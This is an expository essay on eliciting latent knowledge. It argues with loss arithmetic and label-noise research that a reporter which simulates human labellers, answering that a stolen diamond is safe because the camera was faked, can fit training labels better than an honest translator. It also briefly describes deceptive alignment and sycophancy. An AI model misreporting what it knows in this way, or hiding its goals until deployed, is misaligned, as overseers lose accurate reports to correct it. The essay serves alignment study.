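# Why a human-simulating reporter is loss-optimal and not a training bug

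## Training a model to say what it knows, and two reporters that could result

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report facts that it relies on but does not show in its ordinary output. A model that forecasts rain well probably carries information about air pressure and humidity in its internal numbers, even if it prints only a percentage. Such information matters most when people use a model's forecasts to choose actions, because a forecast can look fine and still leave out a fact that would have changed their minds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, named the problem in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the obvious way to train a model to answer questions about what it knows, then describes how that training could go perfectly on every example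 and still produce a model that misinforms its users.

Their running example is a vault that holds a diamond. A camera watches the diamond, and an AI system operates the building's locks, traps and other machinery in ways too intricate for the owner to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, uses recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show. People rate the forecast videos, and a search picks actions whose videos they rate well. Some of those actions protect the diamond. Others swap it for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and their forecast videos look just as good. But to forecast the false picture, the predictor almost certainly had to represent, somewhere in its calculations, that the camera would stop showing the room. Information like this, which is inside the predictor but not visible in the video, is latent knowledge. More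 cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them, because a more capable system might fool those too and because they disliked an arrangement in which owners have to keep buying sensors to guard against their own security system.

They proposed asking the system instead. A second output, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the design to a chess program with two "heads". One is rewarded when White wins and the other when Black wins, and both draw on the same understanding of the game. If the owner can trust the reporter, she needs to understand very little else. She can reject a plan because the reporter answers "no", even if nobody can work out how the tampering would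 happen.

### Training on the questions people can answer

A reporter learns from questions that people have answered. Training gradually adjusts the reporter's parameters to reduce the training loss, a number that measures how far its answers differ from theirs. But people cannot supply reliable answers in the cases that matter most, because the video would fool them.

The simplest plan, which ARC uses as its baseline, is to train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. Christiano and colleagues imagine a weak AI controlling the vault so clumsily that anyone who watches the video and reads the list of actions can tell everything that happened. It may sometimes tamper with the camera, but so crudely that everybody notices. The developers train the reporter on these cases and hope it will still answer correctly when a much stronger system controls the vault and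 people can no longer follow events.

Christiano and colleagues found this hope plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already worked out what is going on and putting that into words seems the most natural way for a reporter to answer. They also observed that people who expect AI alignment to work out in practice often assume, at least implicitly, something like this, that training on answers we are sure of will carry over to answers we cannot check. Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* treats this as a question for experiment. In the discussion of that post, Christiano gave a reason to expect honest reporting to generalize better than good decision-making. Translating one picture of the world into another has a single intended behaviour that stays the same across cases, whereas no uniform rule picks out the right decision.

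A commenter in the same discussion was unconvinced and put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The commenter thought the training data would fit a completely honest model, a coherent but often inaccurate one, and models with every degree of inaccuracy in between. Christiano replied that coherence is demanding, because a model has to understand what people mean by their terms before it can give coherent answers, and that experiments could settle how far honesty generalizes.

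The disagreement depends on the fact that any finite set of examples fits many rules. A model trained on examples not to kill people might have learned that rule, or, as *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out, it might have learned not to kill people whose hair is not purple, if nobody in the data had purple hair. In practice nobody expects the purple-hair rule, because training methods tend to find some models over others that fit the data equally well. This tendency, called inductive bias, usually favours rules without arbitrary exceptions. Christiano and colleagues therefore set aside contrived reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it says "banana". They worry about an alternative to the honest reporter that has no arbitrary exceptions.

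### The two reporters defined

An ontology is the set of things and categories a mind or model uses to describe the world, and the predictor's may differ from a person's. ARC illustrates this with the location of the diamond. A person might consider a few possibilities, such as in the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. A predictor might instead record what is at every point in space. To answer the owner's question, an honest reporter would search those points for the diamond and check which of her options its coordinates fall under. The translation is easy in this toy case. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement accompanying the publication, identifies learning such a mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

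Christiano's notation makes the two candidate reporters exact. The human model of the world has four parts, written (S, P, Ω, O):

- S is the set of possible histories, each a sequence of events such as "the diamond sits on the pedestal all night".
- P is a probability distribution over those histories. It covers both how things are likely to start and how they are likely to change.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, for instance videos.
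- O is a function from S to Ω that gives what one would observe if a particular history took place.

The AI's model is (S′, P′, Ω, O′). It has its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and description O′ of how histories produce observations, but it shares Ω with the human's model because the AI and the human have the same camera. A function c from S′ to S translates each of the AI's histories into the human history that describes the same events. Answer(q, p) is the reply a person would give to question q if her beliefs about the world were the distribution p.

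The human simulator is the reporter that computes

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

In words: take the observation ω, work out what a person would believe after seeing it, and answer from those beliefs. The direct translator is the reporter that computes

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

It takes the beliefs that the AI's own model gives for the same observation, translates them into human terms with c, and answers from the result. (Applying c to a distribution means moving the probability of each AI history onto its translation.) The person in these formulas is idealised and reasons perfectly from her own model. Real people make mistakes, but the important difference between the reporters would remain even if they didn't.

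A hacked camera brings the difference out. Let REAL be the human history in which the diamond stays on the pedestal and the camera shows it, and FAKE the history in which a thief has taken the diamond and the camera plays a false picture of it. REAL′ and FAKE′ are the corresponding histories in the AI's model. The translation c sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE, as it should. The human simulator in effect uses a different map, which goes by way of the observations:

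c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

c\* maps the AI's history s′ to what a person would conclude from the camera footage in s′. The camera shows the same thing in REAL′ and FAKE′, so c\* has to give the same output for both. That output is REAL, because people generally trust a camera that seems to be working.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two reporters can give different answers from the same evidence. Suppose ω is the video and the list of commands the vault executed. The AI's model includes what those commands do to the camera's memory, so it gives FAKE′ a probability of 99%. The direct translator assigns that 99% to FAKE and answers that the diamond is almost certainly gone. The owner can read the commands too, but they look like routine noise to her. Her model allows for hacked cameras but gives a hack in this case a probability of one in a thousand. The human simulator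 therefore answers, with great confidence, that the diamond is safe. A better predictor would not help, because P′ does not appear in the formula for HumanAnswer.

*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) account of a 2022 contest for solutions, returns to the contrast with the example of a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera. The screen shows a film of the undisturbed room. It takes a second to go up on one attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames and leaves no trace on the video. What happens in the room is almost the same on the ninth and tenth attempts, and the direct translator gives almost the same answer about both. The human simulator reports the diamond missing on the first nine attempts and safe on the tenth. In ARC's analysis, this change can occur because the simulator runs the map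 O backwards, from observations to states of the world, and the inverse of a continuous function can be discontinuous.

The function c may not always exist, and Christiano and colleagues concede that they cannot say in general what it should be. Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the human's both forecast well because each corresponds in some way to reality, and that a translator should chain the two correspondences together. But they construct some cases where c is well defined. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor models the individual cells. The humans in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, one of which has size five and travels diagonally. Each object is a particular pattern of cells. To find the probability that an object will be in a certain place at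 a certain time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the cell histories in which its pattern appears there. The human simulator reduces the cell histories to block counts, infers objects from the counts as a human would, and reports the resulting probability.

A reader of the earlier post *A problem and three ideas* argued that a model has no "real" answers to give, only answers more or less useful to people, so there is no sharp line between the honest model and the imitative one. Christiano granted that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but replied that everyone can see how it differs from saying what a human would say, because everyone accepts that humans can be mistaken or manipulated. His example was a model that says "No one entered the datacenter" when someone did enter, seized the drives that held the surveillance logs and edited them.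 The reader answered that "no one" might reasonably mean "no one unauthorised". That reading fits some break-ins, but it does not account for the edited logs. Some cases are therefore ambiguous, but in others the two reporters clearly differ.

### When a model counts as knowing better

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge either. They use a test for counterexamples. Anyone who wants to show that a training method fails must describe a case in which the model gives a bad answer despite knowing better, and must argue for each part of that description:

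- The model understands the question. It is enough that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is plainly wrong. The question should concern something concrete that people can easily grasp, and the situation should be a central example of its kind.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The most convincing evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

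An appendix ties the last condition to the model's workings. Let Z be the fact in dispute, such as whether the camera is showing the room. Z should have effects that people roughly understand, and the best forecast for the predictor's task should depend on Z. Some feature of the predictor's computation should track Z reliably, and the predictor should forecast better because of it. In the case at hand, the forecast should also score much better than it would have if the reporter's answer had been true. For example, suppose a hacked camera is going to play a loop of old footage, and the predictor forecasts that loop down to the sensor noise. That forecast would do badly if the camera were working, so if the reporter says that the camera is working, the mistake is hard to attribute to missing information.

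ARC treats these conditions as strong evidence of knowledge, not as a definition of it, and leaves the final decision to human judgement. That would be a shaky basis for a general theory of machine belief, but it barely weakens the argument about reporters, because the human simulator gives wrong answers in cases that nobody would dispute. ARC deliberately leaves out the disputable ones. For example, a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly committed robbery, but if he replaces it atom by atom over many years, it may not be settled whether the word applies. Similarly, if people blame influenza on miasma, a kind of bad air, and the AI's model contains viruses, ARC would not count a strange answer about miasma as a failure, because the human concept is too vague for most statements about it to be definitely true or false.

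### How the human simulator differs from other failures

The system had the information that the diamond was gone even though the reporter said "yes", because its forecast depended on it. An owner who learns of the false answer would therefore be wrong to blame ignorance. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same distinction with a language model that, asked what happens if you break a mirror, answers that you get seven years of bad luck. In the essay's hypothetical, the same model would call this a superstition if asked whether it is true. It lacked a reason to put the true statement in its first answer.

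Researchers who measure honesty in language models also separate honesty, which is saying what one believes, from accuracy, which is believing what is true. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* introduces MASK, a set of more than 1,000 test scenarios, on the grounds that the usual measures of "truthfulness" mix the two. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic used scenarios from MASK in a collection of about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. The procedure for factual lies is to ask a model a question in a neutral setting to establish what it believes, then apply pressure and check whether it contradicts itself.

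A human simulator could pass that check every time. In the neutral setting, it gives the answer that a person would believe, and if the pressure does not change what a person would believe about the facts, it gives the same answer again. The procedure defines a lie as a departure from a belief that the model has already stated, and the simulator may never state the predictor's belief at all. Nor does it lie in the everyday sense, because a liar looks up the truth and says something else, whereas HumanAnswer has no step that consults the AI's conclusion about the diamond in order to conceal it. Partly for this reason, Christiano and colleagues framed the problem around facts in the outside world and avoided questions about whether a model is "lying" or what it is "trying" to do.

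Deceptive alignment is a more elaborate failure, in which a model has a goal of its own, behaves well during training, and seeks power once deployed. The human simulator needs no goal and no notion of whether it is in training. It always applies the same rule, which gives bad answers wherever observations mislead people. Christiano and colleagues still describe it as a short-sighted way of playing the "training game", because it takes each input separately and produces whatever a person would find most convincing. They also expect a remedy for one failure to help with the other, because in both cases an honest model and a dishonest one can reach the same training loss, so telling them apart requires something other than the loss.

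Sycophancy is the closest to human simulation in its effects, since a sycophantic model also tells people what they are inclined to believe. Anthropic's collection lists it as a separate behaviour, in which a model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. If the owner says the diamond is gone while the video clearly shows it on its pedestal, a sycophantic model agrees with her. A human simulator that models a careful viewer of the video contradicts her, and changes its answer only if the footage changes. Training a model to keep its answer when users disagree might therefore reduce sycophancy without affecting human simulation.

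### The claim in its two forms

The label on a training example records what a person concluded. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, which Christiano and colleagues think discusses essentially the same problem, illustrates this with a chain of causes that starts at a strawberry farm, passes through a strawberry and the user who carries it to a pedestal, and eventually produces a label. A model that fits the labels may have learned to track any link in the chain. In the vault example, the last link before the label is what a person believes after seeing the video and the actions.

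Each training example consists of a question qᵢ, observations ωᵢ and a label aᵢ. Humans produced the labels, so aᵢ = HumanAnswer(qᵢ, ωᵢ), apart from random errors. Christiano and colleagues therefore call the human simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels". It matches every label, so no reporter can have a lower training loss. The direct translator can at best equal that loss, and whether it does depends on the labels.

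If the labels contain systematic errors, meaning wrong answers that one could predict from the situation, training penalises the direct translator for answering those cases correctly. The human simulator reproduces the errors, so it alone is loss-optimal, with the lowest training loss available. If people judged every training example correctly, IntendedAnswer and HumanAnswer agree on every example. Both reporters are then loss-optimal, and inductive bias determines which one training produces. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* likens the outcome to a coin flip, though a real training method may well favour one of them.

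The failure need not come from a training bug in either case, meaning a fault that would vanish if the code, the optimiser and the data collection all worked as designed. The code can be free of errors, the optimiser can reach the lowest possible loss, and the labellers can do exactly what the developers asked, which was to look at the evidence and say what they were confident had happened. A developer who then found that the vault's reporter was a human simulator would have nothing to repair in the training run, because it had produced what it was set up to produce, a reporter whose answers match people's.

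## Predictable label errors make the human simulator the better fit

When labels contain systematic errors, the human simulator fits them strictly better than the direct translator. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Labels record what people believed.
2. The training loss measures agreement with the labels and nothing else.
3. Some of the labellers' errors follow predictably from the situation they were labelling.
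4. The model can predict those errors.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows by arithmetic, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

### What the labels and the loss contain

The premise about labels is roughly right but slightly too narrow, because a person's belief is only the main input to the procedure that produces a label. If developers ask three people and take a majority vote, the best-fitting reporter simulates the vote. If one labeller often hits the wrong key late at night, the best-fitting reporter accounts for that too. Sending someone into the vault to look would produce better labels, but those labels would still record a person's conclusion from evidence. "Human simulator" is therefore shorthand for a reporter that simulates whatever procedure produced the labels.

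In ordinary supervised training, labellers' factual mistakes are not the only thing that favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues point out that when a model has to predict human answers exactly, anything arbitrary in those answers also favours it. Suppose labellers write "yes" on some days and "yes, it is" on others, in a pattern that depends on who is working. The direct translator incurs a small loss on every such label, even though its answers are true. A loss that penalises only answers people judge clearly worse than an alternative would remove this disadvantage. It would not help when a labeller is confidently mistaken, because the labeller then judges the true answer to be clearly worse.

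### The lowest loss a reporter can have

Suppose the reporter gives a probability to each possible answer. The usual training loss is then the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the label, measured in nats. The loss is 0.010 nats if the reporter gave the label a probability of 99%, and 4.605 nats if it gave 1%.

Let x be everything the reporter receives for one example, including the question and the predictor's internal state. Let p(a|x) be the probability that the labelling procedure produces answer a in that situation, and r(a|x) the probability that the reporter gives to a. The expected loss at x splits into two parts:

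−Σₐ p(a|x) ln r(a|x) = H(p) + D(p‖r),

where

H(p) = −Σₐ p(a|x) ln p(a|x) and D(p‖r) = Σₐ p(a|x) ln [p(a|x) / r(a|x)].

H(p) is the entropy of the label, which measures how unpredictable the label remains given x. It does not depend on the reporter. D(p‖r) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from forecasting with r when the labels follow p. It grows without limit as the reporter's probability for a label that does occur approaches zero, so a reporter that confidently disagrees with the labels incurs a large loss.

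The KL divergence is never negative. The proof uses the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = r/p and sum over the answers that can occur:

−D(p‖r) = Σₐ p ln(r/p) ≤ Σₐ p(r/p − 1) = Σₐ r − Σₐ p ≤ 0.

Equality requires r = p. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the reporter outputs the true distribution of human labels given the input. Any other reporter's expected loss exceeds that minimum by the average KL divergence.

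Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term for scores that a forecaster wants to maximise. If S(P, Q) is the expected score for quoting the distribution P when the forecaster believes Q, then S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q), with equality only if P = Q. They recommend such rules partly because the rules encourage forecasters to be honest.

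The log loss rewards honesty only about whatever the score is computed from, so it isn't necessarily a good way to train an honest reporter. A weather forecaster scored on whether it rains does best by stating her real probability of rain. The reporter is scored on the label, so if the predictor's state makes it nearly certain both that the diamond is gone and that the labeller will write "safe", the answer with the best expected score is "safe".

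### Ten thousand videos

Suppose the training set has 10,000 videos. In 100 of them, a thief has taken the diamond and left a fake display in front of the camera, which fools the labeller into writing "safe" every time. The predictor's state contains the truth about all 10,000 videos. Each reporter assigns 99% probability to its own answer.

The human simulator's answer matches every label, so its mean loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.010 nats. The direct translator has the same loss on 9,900 videos and loses 4.605 nats on each of the other 100. Its mean loss is

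0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605 ≈ 0.056 nats.

Suppose instead that there are no fake displays and labellers flip 1% of the labels at random. The two reporters give the same answer about every video, and each confidently disagrees with 1% of the labels. Both have a mean loss of about 0.056.

| | Human simulator | Direct translator | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake display fools the labeller in 1% of videos | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0 |
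| Random slips flip 1% of labels | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

The last column is the entropy of the labels. No reporter can predict random slips, so when the errors are random, the loss can't fall below 0.056. With the fake displays, the situation fully determines the label, so the entropy is zero and each reporter's loss is entirely KL divergence.

A confidence of 99% also suits the translator. If it raised its confidence to 99.9% on every video, it would lose 6.9 nats on each of the 100 bad labels, and its mean loss would rise to 0.070, while the simulator's would fall to 0.001 at the same confidence. The translator could do better by lowering its confidence only on the videos that fool the labeller, but it would need information about what fools people to identify them, and the more it used that information, the less of a translator it would be.

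### Why random slips do no lasting harm

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a general result about random slips, which Angluin and Laird published in 1988. Suppose each yes-or-no label flips with the same probability η, below one half, whatever the example. Let R(h) be the rate at which a rule h gives wrong answers. The rule disagrees with a noisy label in two cases: when the label is right and the rule wrong, with probability (1 − η)R(h), and when the label is wrong and the rule right, with probability η(1 − R(h)). Adding these gives

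R_noisy(h) = η + (1 − 2η)R(h).

This increases with R(h), so the noise doesn't change the order of the rules, and the most truthful rule still fits the labels best in expectation. More data can therefore make up for random errors. The number of examples that suffices for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 4% more at a noise rate of 1% and 25 times as many at 40%.

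The formula depends on η being the same everywhere. Under what Diochnos calls Massart noise, the flip probability η(x) varies between examples but stays below one half, as it might when experts find some cases harder than others. A reporter that always gives the true answer still has the lowest possible expected rate of disagreement with the labels, because the true answer is the most likely label in every case. But log loss favours the simulator. Suppose a display fools 30% of labellers into answering "safe". A simulator that gives "safe" a probability of 30% has an expected loss of 0.61 nats on that video, while a translator that gives it 1% has an expected loss of 1.39. Here the simulator only gives the true answer too low a probability, but once a display fools more than half of the labellers, its most probable answer is the false one.

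A better learning algorithm cannot in general undo such errors from the labels alone. Diochnos describes an extreme case from Kearns and Li. Two rules agree on a common situation and disagree on a rare one, which occurs with probability ε. An adversary who can alter a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples replaces them with wrongly labeled examples of the rare situation, so that its right and wrong labels appear equally often. The data then look the same whichever rule is true, so no algorithm can reliably identify the true one.

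Results for less hostile noise support the same conclusion. *Label Noise* (2024) proves a lower bound for errors that depend on the example. If the noisy labels carry too little information about the true class for up to a fraction ε of examples, every learner's worst-case error is at least (1 − 1/K)ε, where K is the number of classes. For a yes-or-no question, this means getting half of those examples wrong, as random guessing would. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, likewise conclude that noisy samples are not enough without clean samples or strong assumptions. An inductive bias towards honest reporters would be one such assumption, and it would have to come from somewhere other than the labels.

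### How predictable people's mistakes are

Real labelling data support the premise that some errors are predictable. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Three workers labelled each image. About 18% of their labels were wrong, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%. Workers confused trucks and cars much more often than other pairs, and they tended to label deer as horses. In a companion set with 100 classes, where one worker labelled each image, 40% of the labels were wrong. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong.

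Wei and colleagues' figures also show how often people make the same mistake. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the CIFAR-10 images, but all three were right on only 59.79%, so they gave the same wrong label to about 240 images. If they had erred independently and picked a wrong class at random, we would expect three or four such images. The reference labels may be wrong for some of the 240, but that is unlikely to explain the whole excess.

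Errors such as confusing trucks with cars would be predictable from the class alone. Wei and colleagues found that errors also depend on the particular image. *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023) found the same when 32 people labelled aerial and satellite scenes, with mistakes clustering on certain categories and certain images. Image classifiers trained on these labels lost significantly more accuracy than the same kind of networks trained on labels with uniformly random errors. We would expect this if the networks were learning the mistakes, although the drop in accuracy alone does not prove that they were.

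These error rates are a poor guide to how often people would mislabel the vault video. The CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and labellers earned a base pay of three cents for every ten. Well-paid labellers watching clear video would make far fewer mistakes. But extra care and second opinions work best against slips that one person makes and another does not, and less well against a fake display that looks real to everybody. Careful labelling could therefore reduce the number of errors while raising the share that is systematic.

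### Whether the model can predict the mistakes

A labelling mistake gives the simulator an advantage only if the model can predict it. Christiano's example is a labeller who counts the chairs in a room and misses one that is hidden from view. If the model doesn't know the chair is there, both reporters give the same number, so neither has an advantage. If the model does know, the translator counts the chair and disagrees with the label, but the simulator matches the label only if the model can also predict that the labeller will miss it.

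Research on "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a capable student model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, shows that this condition can fail. Such students sometimes end up more accurate than their supervisors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, summarise the existing explanation: a student inherits the errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In the simplest case they analyse, the true answers are a function f, the supervisor's errors are a function e, and the labels are f + e. The student learns the closest function to the labels within the limited set it can represent. Write f∥ and e∥ for the parts of f and e inside that set, and f⊥ and e⊥ for the parts outside it. With unlimited data the student learns f∥ + e∥, and the mean squared errors are

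- student: ‖f⊥‖² + ‖e∥‖²
- supervisor: ‖e∥‖² + ‖e⊥‖².

The student does better than its supervisor whenever ‖e⊥‖² is larger than ‖f⊥‖², that is, whenever the part of the error it fails to learn is larger than the part of the truth it fails to learn. How much of the error it inherits can vary widely for labels of the same quality. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisor's average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

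So models do not always copy the flaws in their labels, but in Li and Cai's setting, the student's own limitations protect it. As the set of functions it can represent grows to include every function, f⊥ and e⊥ both shrink to zero and the student's error becomes exactly the supervisor's. These results cover linear learners with squared loss, so they do not establish what a large neural network will do. Still, the predictor in the vault example is far from limited. It can work out the effects of an intricate attack on a camera, and if people appear in its footage, it needs some model of how people behave. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that a reporter would reuse that model, though they also argue that a reporter could learn to simulate people without it.

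### The strawberry and the button

Yudkowsky's *Look where I’m pointing, not at my finger* (2016) reaches the same conclusion by tracing the causes of a label. Developers want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal, so they have to teach it which situations count. User1 places various objects in front of the AI's webcam, and User2 presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. After training, the AI will be able to make objects itself. A realistic plastic strawberry would get User2 to press the button, and a small robot would get it pressed by running over and pressing it.

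The concept the developers have in mind is an early link in the chain of causes that ends with a button press. Yudkowsky argues that concepts later in the chain should classify the training examples better, provided that the AI understands those links. Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Neither strawberries nor User2's beliefs explain that label, but a model of everything that causes button presses can, because a press is more likely when there is a banana peel on the control-room floor. That model also does no worse on ordinary examples, because it includes strawberries as a cause of presses.

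Entropy makes this exact. Let S be the object on the pedestal, B what User2 believes about it, and L the label. If S affects L only through B, then

H(L|B) = H(L|B, S) ≤ H(L|S),

because extra information cannot raise the average entropy. H(L|B) is the lowest mean log loss that any rule based on B can reach, and H(L|S) is the lowest for any rule based on S. A concept of User2's belief therefore fits at least as well as a concept of strawberries, and strictly better if people sometimes see the same object differently and press accordingly.

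The banana peel also shows that whether an error counts as random depends on what the AI can see and understand. The scarf's label is a random slip to an AI that sees only the pedestal, but partly predictable to one that can see the control-room floor and understands what banana peels do. Yudkowsky therefore expects the problem to appear late. An AI that understands shapes and colours but not people can do no better than a concept of strawberries, and the labels it fails to predict look like noise. When it later comes to understand User2, some of those errors become predictable, and a concept that includes her psychology starts to fit the labels better. Yudkowsky suggests that this may be a "context disaster", a failure that appears only after a system has moved beyond the conditions in which its developers tested it, so tests on the weaker system would not have revealed the problem.

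The threshold is probably not the same for every error. Quite simple networks may be able to predict from the look of an image that workers will call some trucks cars, with no knowledge of psychology. Predicting which new kind of fake display would fool a careful labeller takes much more. A model that has learned only the simple patterns is not yet a human simulator, and could be a direct translator with a few exceptions, such as "answer 'safe' if the display is of this type". Systematic errors rule out the unmodified translator, but a hybrid with all the right exceptions would match the training labels as well as the simulator does, and would still be honest about other kinds of deception. However, the hybrid needs another exception for each new kind of error, while a single model of the labellers covers them all.

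Letting the AI run its own experiments would not correct the mistake. If it makes a plastic strawberry to find out whether plastic counts, User2 presses the button and the AI gets the answer "yes". If it presses the button itself, the result supports the theory that pressing the button is all that matters. Yudkowsky did not consider the problem hopeless for the machine learning of the time. He suggested that an algorithm might detect when its concept of a strawberry starts to include facts about User2. But in the limit of advanced intelligence, he expected that the best classifier of the labels would always depend on facts about her.

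He returned to the point in *AGI Ruin*, a later list of obstacles to alignment on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. There he describes raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable", and concludes that a psychological explanation best predicts people's answers. He calls this a fact about the environment, not the optimiser. If he is right, a better optimiser would only find the psychological explanation sooner.

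### Why more training makes it worse

Compactness determines whether an error is worth learning. If 100 labels out of 10,000 flip at random, listing them takes about 800 bits. That is about as much as the list could ever save in loss, and the list is useless for the next 10,000 videos. A rule such as "people believe this kind of display" may also take several hundred bits, but it applies to every later video of the same kind without needing more bits.

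In the example with the fake displays, the translator's mean loss is about 0.046 nats higher than the simulator's, or 460 nats in total over the 10,000 videos. If the developers collect ten times as many videos and the labellers still make the same mistake in 1% of them, the mean gap stays at 0.046 nats but the total gap grows to 4,600. The correct labels don't offset this gap, because the reporters agree on them. Gneiting and Raftery describe how the parameters with the best mean score approach the true ones as data accumulate. Here the data are labels, so the "true" parameters are those of the process that produced the labels.

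An inductive bias towards honesty would delay this outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that a learner favours the direct translator by 9,000 bits before seeing any data, which means odds of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ to 1. Each video that fools the labeller shifts the odds towards the simulator by a factor of 0.99/0.01 = 99, or 6.63 bits. The head start is therefore gone after 9,000/6.63, or about 1,360, such errors. At an error rate of 1%, that takes about 136,000 videos. Doubling the head start would only double the number of videos.

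Christiano concluded in 2021 that if developers keep collecting data indefinitely, sometimes make mistakes, and do nothing clever to correct or ignore them, training will converge on the instrumental model, his earlier name for the human simulator, however good the inductive bias is. Gradient descent does not literally keep a tally of odds, so 1,360 is not a forecast for any real system. A developer could also try to prevent this convergence by stopping training early or by strengthening the preference for honesty as the dataset grows. Stopping early gives up what the reporter would have learned from the remaining data, and strengthening the preference requires a way of favouring honesty in particular.

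A head start therefore offsets a fixed number of errors, so the error rate that developers can accept falls as the dataset grows. With a billion labels, 1,360 errors would be a rate of about 1.4 in a million. Christiano and colleagues use a stricter standard, in which the training set should contain no errors. By that standard, the error rate has to be well below 1 in 10,000 if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, and around 1 in a billion if training takes a billion examples.

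## Error-free labels leave the two reporters tied

If the developers find and delete every wrong label before training, they remove 100 of the 10,000 videos in the example with the fake displays. On the other 9,900, the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers, and each has a mean loss of 0.010 nats. Deleting the wrong labels therefore removes the simulator's advantage without giving the translator one.

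### Why the loss cannot separate them

A label is correct when the person's answer matches what happened. If the predictor knows what happened, the direct translator's answer matches it too. Keeping only correct labels therefore keeps only the questions for which

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = IntendedAnswer(q, ω).

The training loss depends on a reporter only through its answers to the questions in the training set. If two reporters answer all of those questions identically, they get the same score under log loss, squared error, accuracy or any other measure of agreement with the labels. Christiano and colleagues make this point and add that it isn't obvious which of the two training would find. With error-free labels, the human simulator is therefore tied for the lowest loss, and nothing in the loss favours it over the other reporter.

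Testing the reporter on fresh videos does not help if the developers choose them the same way they chose the training videos. Suppose they hold back 10,000 correctly labelled videos and the trained reporter gets every one right. By a standard calculation, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on videos of this kind is below about 3 in 10,000. A human simulator would achieve this result as easily as a direct translator, because the filter excludes any video that fools the labeller. The bound on the error rate does not cover those excluded videos.

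Error-free labels are also the best result filtering could achieve. Real developers have no list of wrong labels to delete. They can ask people to skip questions they are unsure about, which removes many mistakes but keeps the ones people make confidently.

*Split Personality Training* (2026), which describes a way to give a language model a second, honest persona, states that if a reviewer who sees only the model's output could have written the training examples, the easiest strategy for the model is to simulate that reviewer. This is a stronger claim than a tie, because equal loss doesn't determine which reporter is easier to learn. That depends on the inductive bias of the training method.

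### What ARC's methods for imperfect data achieve

Christiano and colleagues propose four ways of coping with labelling errors. All of them reduce the simulator's advantage, and none is meant to give the translator an advantage of its own.

**The loss can penalise only clear mistakes.** For each answer A, the system generates an alternative A′. A person compares them, and A receives a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, the reporter doesn't have to match people's wording or their exact degree of confidence. Log loss does penalise differences in confidence. If the labellers are correctly certain that the diamond is safe but the predictor gives this a probability of 90%, the translator has a log loss of 0.105 nats and a simulator that predicts the label with certainty has none, although nobody has made a mistake. An exact tie therefore requires either a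 loss that tolerates such differences or questions about which the predictor is as sure as the labellers.

People can seldom call a probability unambiguously wrong. If a forecast gives the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room and the diamond stays, the forecast may have been unlucky rather than bad. Christiano and colleagues suggest having the predictor sample one definite course of events at a time and asking the reporter what happens in it. Instead of forecasting 10%, the reporter then answers "gone" in about nine samples out of ten, and people can judge each answer separately. A drawback of a forgiving loss is that more reporters reach the minimum, so the choice among them depends more on inductive bias.

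Developers could train an AI critic to warn a human labeller how the footage might mislead her. Her errors do harm when she is confident and wrong. If the critic makes her unsure, she gives no label. Christiano and colleagues don't mind if this happens often, as long as enough confident judgements remain. They expect the critic's task to be relatively easy for an AI that can predict events, people's judgements and the truth. They acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated critic might be able to make a person doubt anything, but they hope that techniques such as debate between AI systems would prevent this.

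If the critic catches 99 of the 100 fake displays, one wrong label remains, and the simulator still fits better by 4.6 nats over the whole dataset. If the critic catches the last one too, the two reporters tie, because each time the labeller withholds judgement, the dataset loses an example on which the reporters differed.

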